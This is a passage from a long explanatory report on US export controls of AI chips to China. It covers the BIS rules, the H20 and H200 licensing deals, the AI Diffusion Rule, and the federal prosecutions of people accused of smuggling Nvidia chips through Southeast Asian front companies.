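Under the 2022 rule, whether an export needed a licence depended mostly on where the chips were going. A Chinese company could not freely import an A100, but its subsidiary in Singapore could buy one there. BIS cited credible public reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using chips in data centres outside China.

The October 2023 rule closed that route with a headquarters test, which required exporters to get a licence before knowingly supplying a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, just as if they were supplying the parent. BIS would refuse these applications by default. It said it wanted to stop Chinese companies from "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" to train their models. BIS also began requiring licences to export the chips to many countries outside the embargo, including Saudi Arabia,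 the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It would approve most of those applications by default, so the requirement mainly gave officials a record of who was buying.

The headquarters test depends on ownership, so a Malaysian company with Malaysian owners could still buy H100s and rent all of them to a customer in Beijing. BIS knew of the problem, and in the same document it asked cloud companies how it might regulate them and whether they should have to check customers' identities. It limited such rentals in its remote-access rule of November 2026.

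### Why BIS controlled memory

TPP leaves out memory, which often limits an AI chip's performance. To produce each new word or part of a word, a language model has to use nearly all its weights, which the chip must first fetch from memory. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, or about 1.7 trillion weights at two bytes each. Each weight needs only one multiplication and one addition, so the chip does about 3.4 trillion operations a second for a single user. It could do 989 trillion, so more than 99 per cent of its arithmetic capacity is unused.

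Operators reduce the waste by serving many users together, because the chip can then use each weight it fetches for all their requests. But each user's conversation also takes up memory, which limits how many users the chip can serve at once. Training reuses each weight more often, so it depends less on reading speed, though it still needs memory for the weights and intermediate results. TPP can therefore be a very misleading measure of performance. The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, but it has more memory and reads it about a fifth faster, so it can answer a single user sooner.

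High-bandwidth memory makes these speeds possible, and in 2024 Chinese manufacturers had barely begun to produce it. Huawei and other Chinese designers relied on foreign memory, chiefly from Samsung, and Reuters reported in August 2024 that they were stockpiling it in anticipation of controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed those controls on 2 December. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) justified them by citing the memory capacity and bandwidth that advanced AI models need, and gave companies until 31 December to comply with them. Chinese buyers therefore had four more weeks to stockpile, despite what BIS had written about the practice in 2023.

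A typical HBM3 stack moves 819 gigabytes a second and covers a little over 100 square millimetres, so its bandwidth density is more than three times the limit of 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. But BIS applied that limit only to memory sold separately. Memory already mounted beside a processor was exempt and fell under the rules for the processor, so Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China with 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. The memory rule was aimed at Chinese chip designers and did not yet affect Nvidia's business in China.

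BIS told commenters in 2023 that it wanted to control "key gateway items" that China needed but did not make, and it acknowledged that restrictions might give Chinese suppliers an opening. For memory chips, it tried to prevent this by also restricting the tools used to make them. Its first definition of advanced memory missed some factories because it used figures from an industry roadmap instead of from chips in production. In January 2025 BIS brought those factories under the definition by raising the maximum memory cell size from the 0.0019 square micrometres set in December to 0.0026.

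### TSMC's dies in Huawei's chips

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found a die made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020, when the rule against doing so took effect. It reported the discovery to the Commerce Department and stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching die. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo and 15 other companies to the Entity List in January 2025.

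In March 2025 CSIS reported that government officials estimated TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had them all. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, put the number at nearly three million. Huawei's next accelerator, the 910C, uses two dies, so two million would be enough for a million chips, less any lost in packaging. Most estimates of the number of Nvidia chips smuggled into China in 2024 are much lower. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

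If the estimates are right, the biggest known leak in these years came from someone ordering dies from the factory under another company's name, not from smuggled servers. BIS had tried to prevent this in October 2023 by telling chip factories to treat an order as suspicious if the product would have more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. But the warning applied only if the factory knew about both, and a factory that shipped bare dies to another company for packaging might not know what memory would be packaged with them.

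The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed further weaknesses when it issued its foundry due-diligence rule in January 2025. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors were powerful enough to need a licence. A customer could also order dies just under that number and have a packaging company combine them into a larger chip. Contracts could forbid the foundry to examine the design file, and even with the file, the foundry would struggle to work out how fast the chip would be. BIS wrote that the risk of customers misdescribing their chips was "not hypothetical", though its explanation did not mention the Huawei case.

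Until then, a factory could generally accept a customer's description unless something looked wrong. BIS reversed the burden of proof by making factories and packaging companies presume that a modern processor is a controlled chip. It approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Sony, and 24 packagers. Other designers based in Taiwan or certain allied countries could qualify if they gave the factory information about themselves and their chips, which the factory would pass on to BIS every quarter. After 13 April 2026, these designers would have to apply for approval and would keep their status for only 180 days while they waited.

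Companies headquartered in China cannot become approved designers. BIS reasoned that they might face "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" to get advanced chips made. A Chinese designer of phone processors can still use TSMC, but either TSMC or an approved packager must package the chip and confirm that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, presumably because ordinary processors keep gaining transistors.

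BIS put most of the work on the factories because so few can make such chips. This is sensible, and a chip's transistor count is much harder to fake than the claims in a sales brochure. But the rule burdens many customers who never wanted an AI chip, and it does nothing about dies from Chinese factories.

### From the China Initiative to the Strike Force

These rules gave investigators more to enforce while the Justice Department was changing how it handled China cases. In November 2018 the department had started the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Prosecutors also used it against academics accused of hiding Chinese funding or positions from American grant agencies. Several of these cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, and prosecutors dropped charges against Gang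 Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2022.

Civil rights groups and university scientists complained that the programme amounted to ethnic profiling. MIT Technology Review counted 148 defendants in December 2021 and found that almost nine in ten were of Chinese heritage. That figure alone cannot prove bias, since the programme was looking for people with ties to China, but it helps explain why many scientists felt under suspicion. Matthew Olsen, the head of the National Security Division, ended the initiative in February 2022. He said a review had found no evidence of bias in the department's decisions, but that grouping cases under the initiative's name had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

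A year later Olsen and Matthew Axelrod, who was in charge of export enforcement at BIS, became co-leaders of a programme organised around technology instead of a single country. The Department of Justice's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*, issued on 16 February 2023, named China, Iran, Russia and North Korea as adversaries that the government wanted to keep from getting advanced technology. The technologies it listed included supercomputing, AI, quantum computing and biosciences.

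The Strike Force brought together agents from the FBI, BIS and Homeland Security Investigations with prosecutors from 14 US Attorneys' offices in 12 metropolitan regions. It aimed to combine BIS's licence records, the FBI's counterintelligence agents and informants, and the prosecutors' power to seek warrants. Its members were also meant to find targets through intelligence and data analysis, train field offices, and work with companies and foreign governments. For example, an analyst might search shipping records for a firm that was founded just after a new control and immediately began buying the controlled goods.

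In May 2023 the Strike Force announced its first five cases. Prosecutors alleged that:

- a Greek businessman had procured military and quantum-related technology for Russia;
- two Russians had sent aircraft parts to Russian airlines;
- a Chinese national had tried to supply Iran with a graphite used in missiles;
- a former Apple engineer had stolen source code for self-driving systems;
- an engineer in California had stolen software for smart manufacturing and offered it to Chinese companies.

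None of them was about AI chips. By its first anniversary the Strike Force had 14 public cases, and much of its work concerned Russia. The case closest to AI came in March 2024, when prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing the company's AI chip and data centre designs. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. That case concerned stolen information, and the first publicised American prosecutions for smuggling AI accelerators to China came only in August 2025.

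The scarcity of early cases is weak evidence about how much AI chip smuggling was going on by 2024. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made Russian supply networks an urgent priority, and export investigations often take years. Chinese companies also had less reason to smuggle AI chips at first, because they could simply buy an H800 until October 2023. Smuggling then became much more attractive, just as the Strike Force was completing its first year.

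### The size of BIS

BIS had very little money for its new responsibilities. Congress gave it about $191 million in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024, which had to cover licensing, rule-writing and enforcement for the controls on Russia as well as those on China. Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2024 was $60.9 billion, so the company took in more than BIS's annual budget every 28 hours. In December 2023, Raimondo compared the budget to "the cost of a few fighter jets" and asked Congress for more.

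BIS had about 150 special agents in these years to investigate violations of all its controls. It also had roughly a dozen export control officers abroad, who visited buyers to check that goods were where the paperwork said and that the declared user was using them. One officer covered all of Southeast Asia. Checking AI servers properly means getting into a data centre, finding the machines and comparing their serial numbers with the seller's records. That officer could do this at some of the region's sites, but would have little time to go back and see whether the servers were still there.

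## January 2025 to January 2026: from worldwide licensing to selling some chips to China

At the end of 2024, BIS required a licence to send AI chips to China, to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and to a few dozen other countries. A Brazilian or Polish company with no Chinese parent could buy any number of them without a licence. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to bring the whole world into one licensing system. By January 2026, the Trump administration had abandoned that system and made it possible for Nvidia to sell China the H200, which has three times the TPP of the A100, a chip BIS had stopped Nvidia from selling to China in 2022.

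### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the worldwide licensing system in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which companies and lawyers called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule took effect on 13 January, but exporters had until 15 May to comply.

Until then BIS had tried to keep even small numbers of chips from the armed forces and intelligence services of hostile countries. It now focused on large clusters in countries that were not hostile. It feared that chips there might end up in China, and that someone might steal a leading model from a data centre abroad. But it did not want a ban, because it expected American developers to need overseas data centres and thought foreign companies would find good uses for AI that American ones would miss.

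BIS's solution was to require a licence to export the most powerful chips to any country, and then exempt many buyers on terms that depended on where they were based. Eighteen partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, got the best terms. Companies based there could buy without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips to outsiders or rent outsiders enough of them to train a leading model. BIS kept its policy of refusing licences for China and the other countries under a US arms embargo. Every other country, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland, got quotas.

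BIS expressed the quotas in TPP. Dividing them by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives a rough number of chips.

| Buyers in the middle group | Limit (TPP) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, licensed sales, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One approved data-centre company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
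| The same company and country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Newer chips would have used up the quotas faster. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100 and H200, has a TPP of about 36,000, so a country's quota of 790 million TPP would have covered only about 22,000 of them. A government could double its country's quota by giving Washington security assurances.

BIS offered much larger quotas to companies that accepted its security conditions. It set these quotas about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Cloud companies from the United States and the eighteen partners could also apply for a single approval covering most of the world, but they could put no more than 25 per cent of their computing power outside those countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the group. American companies had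 to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of the training without needing the chips, and BIS pointed out that the copy can be sent anywhere in the world instantly. The control covered only the most advanced models whose developers kept the weights private, and it placed no new limits on using a model over a network. A bank in Warsaw could therefore have kept using the best American model, but the developer could have stored the weights in Poland only under strict security conditions.

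### The objections, and the decision not to enforce

On the day the rule came out, Nvidia vice president Ned Finkle called it "unprecedented and misguided" and said it would weaken American companies without improving American security. The rule counted ten European Union members among the favoured partners and left out the other seventeen. European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič responded that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy chips without limits. The rule also divided the EU's single market. Goods travel from Germany to Poland without a customs check, but a German company would have needed the US government's permission to move a few thousand of its own H100s to Warsaw.

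Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted the security conditions but opposed the quotas. He argued that countries unsure of getting enough American chips would turn to Chinese suppliers. That risk was small in early 2025, when Huawei could not make enough AI chips for China, but governments plan data centres years ahead and the quotas ran to the end of 2027. Anthropic, an American AI developer, supported the rule and wanted parts of it tightened. It asked BIS to lower the 1,700-chip limit on sales without a licence, because smugglers could stay under it by placing many smaller orders.

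On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. President Trump was in the Gulf that week, announcing large AI data-centre projects in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The rule would have put both countries under quotas. His administration then negotiated access country by country, and in July 2026 it loosened its controls on the Emirates.

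BIS never wrote the replacement. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who runs BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that he did not think the rule was "worth replacing", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The rule's text stayed in the regulations until BIS formally repealed it in November 2026.

### The H20

The Trump administration was at first stricter than its predecessor about sales to China. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The requirement also applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. The government told Nvidia it was worried that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), from the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes the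 requirement as an important bargaining chip in the tariff dispute between the United States and China. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and orders that it could no longer use.

In July the government reversed course, and Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, linked the change to a trade deal on rare-earth magnets. He also told CNBC that the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack".

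In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China in exchange for permission to sell the chips there, and that AMD would do the same for a similar chip, the MI308. He said he had asked for 20 per cent and that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had bargained him down.

It was hard to find a law that allowed this. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application. The government can charge exporters for services they use, but in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo, which made it a tax. A share of sales revenue also depends on the value of what is sold, so it looks much like that charge. Nvidia told investors later in August that the government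 had not published any regulation putting the arrangement into effect. Nvidia and AMD had the clearest standing to sue, but they had a reason not to, because they wanted the licences.

Beijing then undermined the deal by discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20. On 31 July China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a hidden means of tracking it or shutting it down. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, which they had proposed to catch smugglers. Nvidia denied that the chip had any such feature. The Financial Times reported that some Chinese officials had found Lutnick's remark about addiction insulting. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so the American government's 15 per cent share would have been at most $7.5 million.

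### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

Trump made a larger concession on 8 December 2025, when he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and their successors. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, and so the same TPP of 15,832, nearly seven times the H20's. It has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and reads it at 4,800 gigabytes a second.

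The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. Under the new rule, it considers applications case by case if a chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, falls just within these limits. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both. Exporters of chips within the limits must also meet conditions on supply, testing and customers.

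The supply conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, and that it will not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. Total exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers for use in the United States since the product's launch. If Nvidia had shipped two million H200s to those customers, it could send China one million. A chip made only for China, as the H800 was, would have an allowance of zero, so Nvidia can't use these rules to sell another chip designed just for that market. But the cap applies to each product separately, so it does not limit the total computing power that China can buy.

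An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment in the United States before export. It checks the chips' TPP, memory and link speed against the application. The test would expose a mislabelled chip, but it can't show who will use the chips.

BIS relies on the buyer to keep the chips physically secure and to screen anyone who uses them over a network. In its application, the exporter must describe how the buyer will do both and confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence use. It must also list the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A cloud company that rents out the chips may not give model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the application unless BIS agrees.

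These conditions are hard to reconcile with BIS's reasoning in October 2022, when it restricted sales to everyone because sellers could not tell which customers served the army. In 2026 it asked sellers to make that distinction again, using information that largely comes from the Chinese buyer. BIS did not explain in the rule what had made this information more reliable.

BIS also still refuses by default to license H200s for a Chinese company's subsidiary in, for example, Malaysia, even though the parent might get the same chip in Beijing. This is odd, because if the concern is Chinese access to computing power, the location should make little difference. American inspectors would probably also find it easier to visit the machines in Malaysia.

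### The 25 per cent charge

Trump said in December that the United States would receive 25 per cent of the H200 sales. The BIS rule does not mention any payment. Trump imposed the charge separately on 14 January, as a tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten to impair national security. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the export policy. Trump exempted chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses, so the tariff applied to chips on their way to China.

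The United States can collect an import tariff on a chip sold to China only if the chip enters the country first. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so shipping it directly to China would avoid the tariff. The BIS rule prevents this by requiring the tests to take place in the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) adds that BIS still presumes it will refuse shipments to China from other countries. H200s therefore fly from Taiwan to the United States, where the importer pays the tariff and a laboratory tests a sample, and then to China.

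The tariff has a firmer legal basis than the H20 arrangement, because Congress has given the president power over imports and the Constitution's ban applies to taxes on exports. A challenger could still argue that a tariff paid almost entirely on goods in transit to China is in effect an export tax. As with the H20, the company best placed to make that argument wanted to sell the chips, which gave it a reason not to.

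### How many H200s reached China

Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by February 2026, according to *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* (Kozlowskyj, 2026). By May the Commerce Department had approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, but none had received any chips. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that "very few" had shipped. His statement also covered Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

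By then Beijing was the main obstacle to sales. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) cites an August Financial Times report that Washington had cleared companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, but that ByteDance and Tencent had received only about 10,000 each. If all ten approved companies had the same ceiling, the American licences allowed about a million chips. Chinese officials were reportedly planning to let in fewer than 200,000, for training models, and wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for running them. They also wanted buyers to keep American chips outside the mainland. Hong Kong suited both governments because BIS treats it as part of China and Chinese customs does not.

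The best figure for sales comes from Nvidia. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive since Huang resigned in November 2026, told investors on 17 November that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She said Nvidia was no longer shipping them and gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The sales made up about 2 per cent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue that quarter. At roughly $30,000 a chip, they would amount to about 80,000 H200s.

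AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) gives a much larger figure. It reports that two unnamed people told Reuters in early November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. If those were the chips in Nvidia's accounts, they would have cost $4,000 each, which is far too little. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of them as sales, some may have come through other channels, or the sources may have been wrong. It seems reasonably safe to say that several large Chinese companies had about 10,000 each on the mainland by November 2026, which adds up to tens of thousands of chips.

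### Denial or dependence

These reversals reflect two theories of how to stay ahead of China. One is to deny China computing power. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made this case in January 2025. He expected that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips to build and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get those chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, similarly opposed the H20 sales, saying the chips would help China develop its AI.

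The other theory is that Chinese developers should keep depending on American chips. Huang was its most persistent advocate, and Lutnick and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, also supported it. Developers write programs for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, the company's own software, and moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting some of their code. If Nvidia stays in the Chinese market, most developers will not switch, and Huawei will go without their money and their help in finding faults. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

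Both men had a commercial interest, because Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and Nvidia wanted to sell to them. Their theories lead to different predictions.

| | Denial | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| If China can buy H200s freely | Chinese models catch up with American ones | Huawei sells fewer chips, and developers stay with CUDA |
| If it cannot | Chinese developers stay short of computing power and fall behind | Huawei gains customers, improves faster and begins to compete abroad |
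| Evidence against the theory | Chinese models keep pace with far fewer chips | Huawei grows just as fast while Nvidia is selling |

Both theories can be right, over different periods. Denying China chips could hold it back for three years and leave it with a stronger chip industry in ten. Someone will accept that trade-off if they expect the decisive advances in AI within those three years, but not if they expect a long commercial contest. Selling H200s to China will not slow Huawei much if its main constraint is chipmaking equipment, because it would already be selling every chip it can make.

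Conditions in late 2026 support the case for denial on this point. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. With chips this scarce, a company that gets H200s will probably use them alongside Huawei's, adding to China's total computing power. Imports would displace Chinese chips only once buyers had enough of both. Supporters of dependence can fairly answer that the two governments created the shortage, and that nobody has tried selling without limits.

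Beijing's conduct lends some support to each side. It kept most of the H200s out to protect Chinese chipmakers, which suggests it thought foreign competition would hurt them. But it made an exception for training, where it evidently considered the American chips worth having. The larger problem for the dependence strategy is that it needs the Chinese government's cooperation. Buyers who have lost access to the A100, then the H800, then the H20 have good reason to fear losing the H200 too, and more reason the more openly American officials talk of addiction.

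Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia, though. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules. The orders were worth over $35 billion at list prices, more than fourteen times the licensed Hopper sales in Nvidia's accounts. Such orders may keep many Chinese developers using Nvidia's software without Nvidia selling them its better data-centre chips.

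### Security and revenue

Critics of both deals thought the payments showed that security was not guiding the government's decisions. Taking 15 per cent of the revenue in August 2025, they argued, did not make the H20 any safer if it had been dangerous enough to ban in April. If the chip was harmless, the government was charging for a licence that it had no security reason to require.

The administration replied that the chips it released were no longer the important ones. Trump called the H20 obsolete, and Lutnick described it as Nvidia's fourth-best chip. For the H200, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) said that sales to approved customers would strengthen national security. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, Kessler argued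 that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would help the American technology industry. On this view, the taxpayer gets a share of the profit only after officials decide that a sale is safe.

That is not contradictory. It amounts to adding a charge to the "sliding scale" of selling China older chips, which Sullivan gave up in 2022. The H200 is a less convincing example than the H20, since Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese alternatives still could not match the H200. The reply also depends on officials judging the risk before they discuss the price, but by Trump's own account of the H20 deal, he made the payment a condition of his approval.

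A 25 per cent tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would raise about $600 million, too little to sway a government that spends nearly $20 billion a day. Trade concessions are a more plausible influence. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July 2026 that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip", and that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese company to the Entity List since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Kessler defended the department's record and stressed the importance of enforcing existing restrictions. A month earlier, Reuters had reported that the department was holding back more than 100 listings, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory maker ChangXin, while the administration tried to avoid a new dispute with Beijing.

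## August 2025 to November 2026: the FBI, the Justice Department and the smuggling prosecutions

While the Trump administration was deciding which chips to license for sale to China, federal agents were arresting people suspected of sending chips there without a licence. Agents made the first publicised arrests near Los Angeles in August 2025. On 17 November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department reported a total of seventeen defendants in six investigations. Some have pleaded guilty, and the others are presumed innocent.

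### How investigators build a case

An investigation often starts with a sale that makes no commercial sense. BIS can search the declarations that American exporters file, a bank can report a strange payment, and a server maker can report a customer who won't say where the machines will run. The Commerce Department's own monitoring produced the lead on Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in 2024. BIS agents visited the company in June 2025, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

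ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California, opened shortly after BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips in 2022. According to the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, export records indicate that ALX made at least 21 shipments to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Freight forwarders arrange transport and have little use for AI chips themselves. None of the supposed recipients had paid ALX. Its money came from Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024.

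Those records suggested where the chips were going but did not show what the people running ALX knew. Agents searched the office and seized the phones of Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28. According to the Justice Department, the phones contained messages about sending controlled chips to China through Malaysia to evade American law.

Several agencies usually share the work. The FBI brings in its Counterintelligence and Espionage Division, which has informants and knows how foreign governments buy technology through private companies. BIS agents can establish that a chip needed a licence and that nobody had one. Homeland Security Investigations can use border powers to inspect outgoing cargo. The Defense Criminal Investigative Service, part of the Pentagon inspector general's office, has joined some cases. The FBI investigated ALX with BIS, but the Justice Department did not credit the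 FBI with investigating a chip case in Tampa, Florida, three months later.

Prosecutors can begin with a complaint, an agent's sworn account of the evidence, or ask a grand jury for an indictment. Both require only probable cause, far less than the proof needed at trial, and a grand jury hears only the government's side. About nine in ten federal defendants plead guilty, usually in the hope of a shorter sentence, and prosecutors sometimes gain a witness against the next person in the chain.

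### What prosecutors must prove

To convict someone under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), prosecutors must show that the chips needed a licence, that none had been granted, and that the defendant acted wilfully. BIS can usually establish the first two points from its own files, so the main dispute at trial is likely to be over wilfulness. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun dealing, the Supreme Court held that a person can act wilfully if he knows his conduct is unlawful, even if he does not know which law forbids it. Courts have generally taken the same approach in export cases. A trader who has never heard of control code 3A090 can therefore be guilty if he knew it was illegal to send the chips to China.

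People who never exported anything can be charged with conspiracy, because the crime is the agreement, whether or not the chips arrived. But prosecutors have to prove that each defendant knowingly joined the plan, which can be hard with a supplier. An American distributor needs no export licence to sell an H100 to a company in Florida. If that company then smuggles the chip to China, the distributor is guilty of conspiracy only if he knew about the plan and meant to help.

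Smuggling, a separate offence, covers knowingly exporting goods contrary to any American law and carries up to ten years in prison, compared with twenty under ECRA. Prosecutors can also charge someone with lying on an export declaration. Even without that charge, the lie helps show that the exporter knew the shipment was illegal, because someone who believed it was legal would have little reason to invent a customer.

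Prosecutors can also bring money laundering charges, even if the buyer in China paid with honestly earned money. The American statute covers hiding the proceeds of crime, but it also forbids sending money into or out of the country to promote certain crimes, including smuggling. A bank transfer from Shenzhen that pays for illegal exports can therefore be an offence in itself, with a maximum sentence of twenty years.

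### The cases

Besides the Super Micro case of March 2026, five investigations had produced public charges by November 2026.

| Defendants and date announced | Period | Chips and value | Alleged route to China | Charges | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and Yang (ALX Solutions), August 2025 | October 2022 to July 2025 | Nvidia chips including H100s, tens of millions of dollars | Singapore and Malaysia | ECRA violation | Geng freed on bond and Yang awaiting a detention hearing, August 2025 |
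| Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen, November 2025 | September 2023 to November 2025 | 400 A100s exported; H100 computers and 50 H200s stopped; $3.89 million received | Malaysia and Thailand | ECRA, smuggling and money laundering | A guilty plea by a Tampa man, reported 8 December 2026 |
| Hsu, Hao Global, Yuan and Gong (Operation Gatekeeper), December 2025 | October 2024 to May 2025 for Hsu | H100s and H200s, at least $160 million exported or attempted | American warehouses, then China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | Smuggling and unlawful export (Hsu and Hao Global); ECRA conspiracy (Yuan); smuggling conspiracy (Gong) | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty, October 2025; Yuan and Gong in custody, December 2025 |
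| Zheng, Kelly and English, March 2026 | Before March 2026 | Controlled AI chips, millions of dollars | Thailand | Conspiracy, ECRA and smuggling | Charged, March 2026 |
| Lui (EarthMade Computer), October 2026 | 2023 to 2024 | Servers with American GPUs, more than $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | ECRA conspiracy, smuggling and money laundering conspiracy | Arrested 1 October 2026 |

ALX is the kind of new company that Strike Force analysts could look for in shipping records. Reuters reporter Freifeld identified Nvidia's H100 as one of the chips in the complaint. Geng and Yang each face up to 20 years in prison. In August 2025 a judge released Geng on a $250,000 bond, and the court scheduled an arraignment, where defendants answer the charges, for 11 September.

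#### The estate agency in Tampa

The next case was much smaller in value. Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that bought Nvidia chips and never took part in a property deal, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Greg Kehoe, the US Attorney in Tampa, called the company "a complete front", as FOX 13 Tampa Bay's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reported. Prosecutors allege that Ho and Jing Chen, another Tampa resident, sent the chips to other front companies in Malaysia and Thailand.

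Prosecutors accuse Brian Raymond of Huntsville, Alabama, of supplying the chips as part of the conspiracy. According to Fortune (2025), the indictment describes him as the chief executive and sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs. To prove that he was part of the conspiracy, prosecutors need evidence that he knew more about Janford than its name and delivery address.

The group allegedly completed two exports between October 2024 and January 2025, totalling 400 A100s. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and a batch of 50 H200s. Prosecutors brought charges over all four and asked to keep the H200s. Ho faced 18 counts, Raymond 12, and Li and Chen four each. The maximum terms on Ho's counts add up to 330 years, but judges usually let the terms for a single scheme run at the same time, so the total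 is not a guide to the likely sentence.

On 8 December 2026, *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* (Axelbank, 2026) reported that a Tampa man who had used the fake property office had pleaded guilty to export violations. His plea does not establish what the other defendants knew.

#### Operation Gatekeeper

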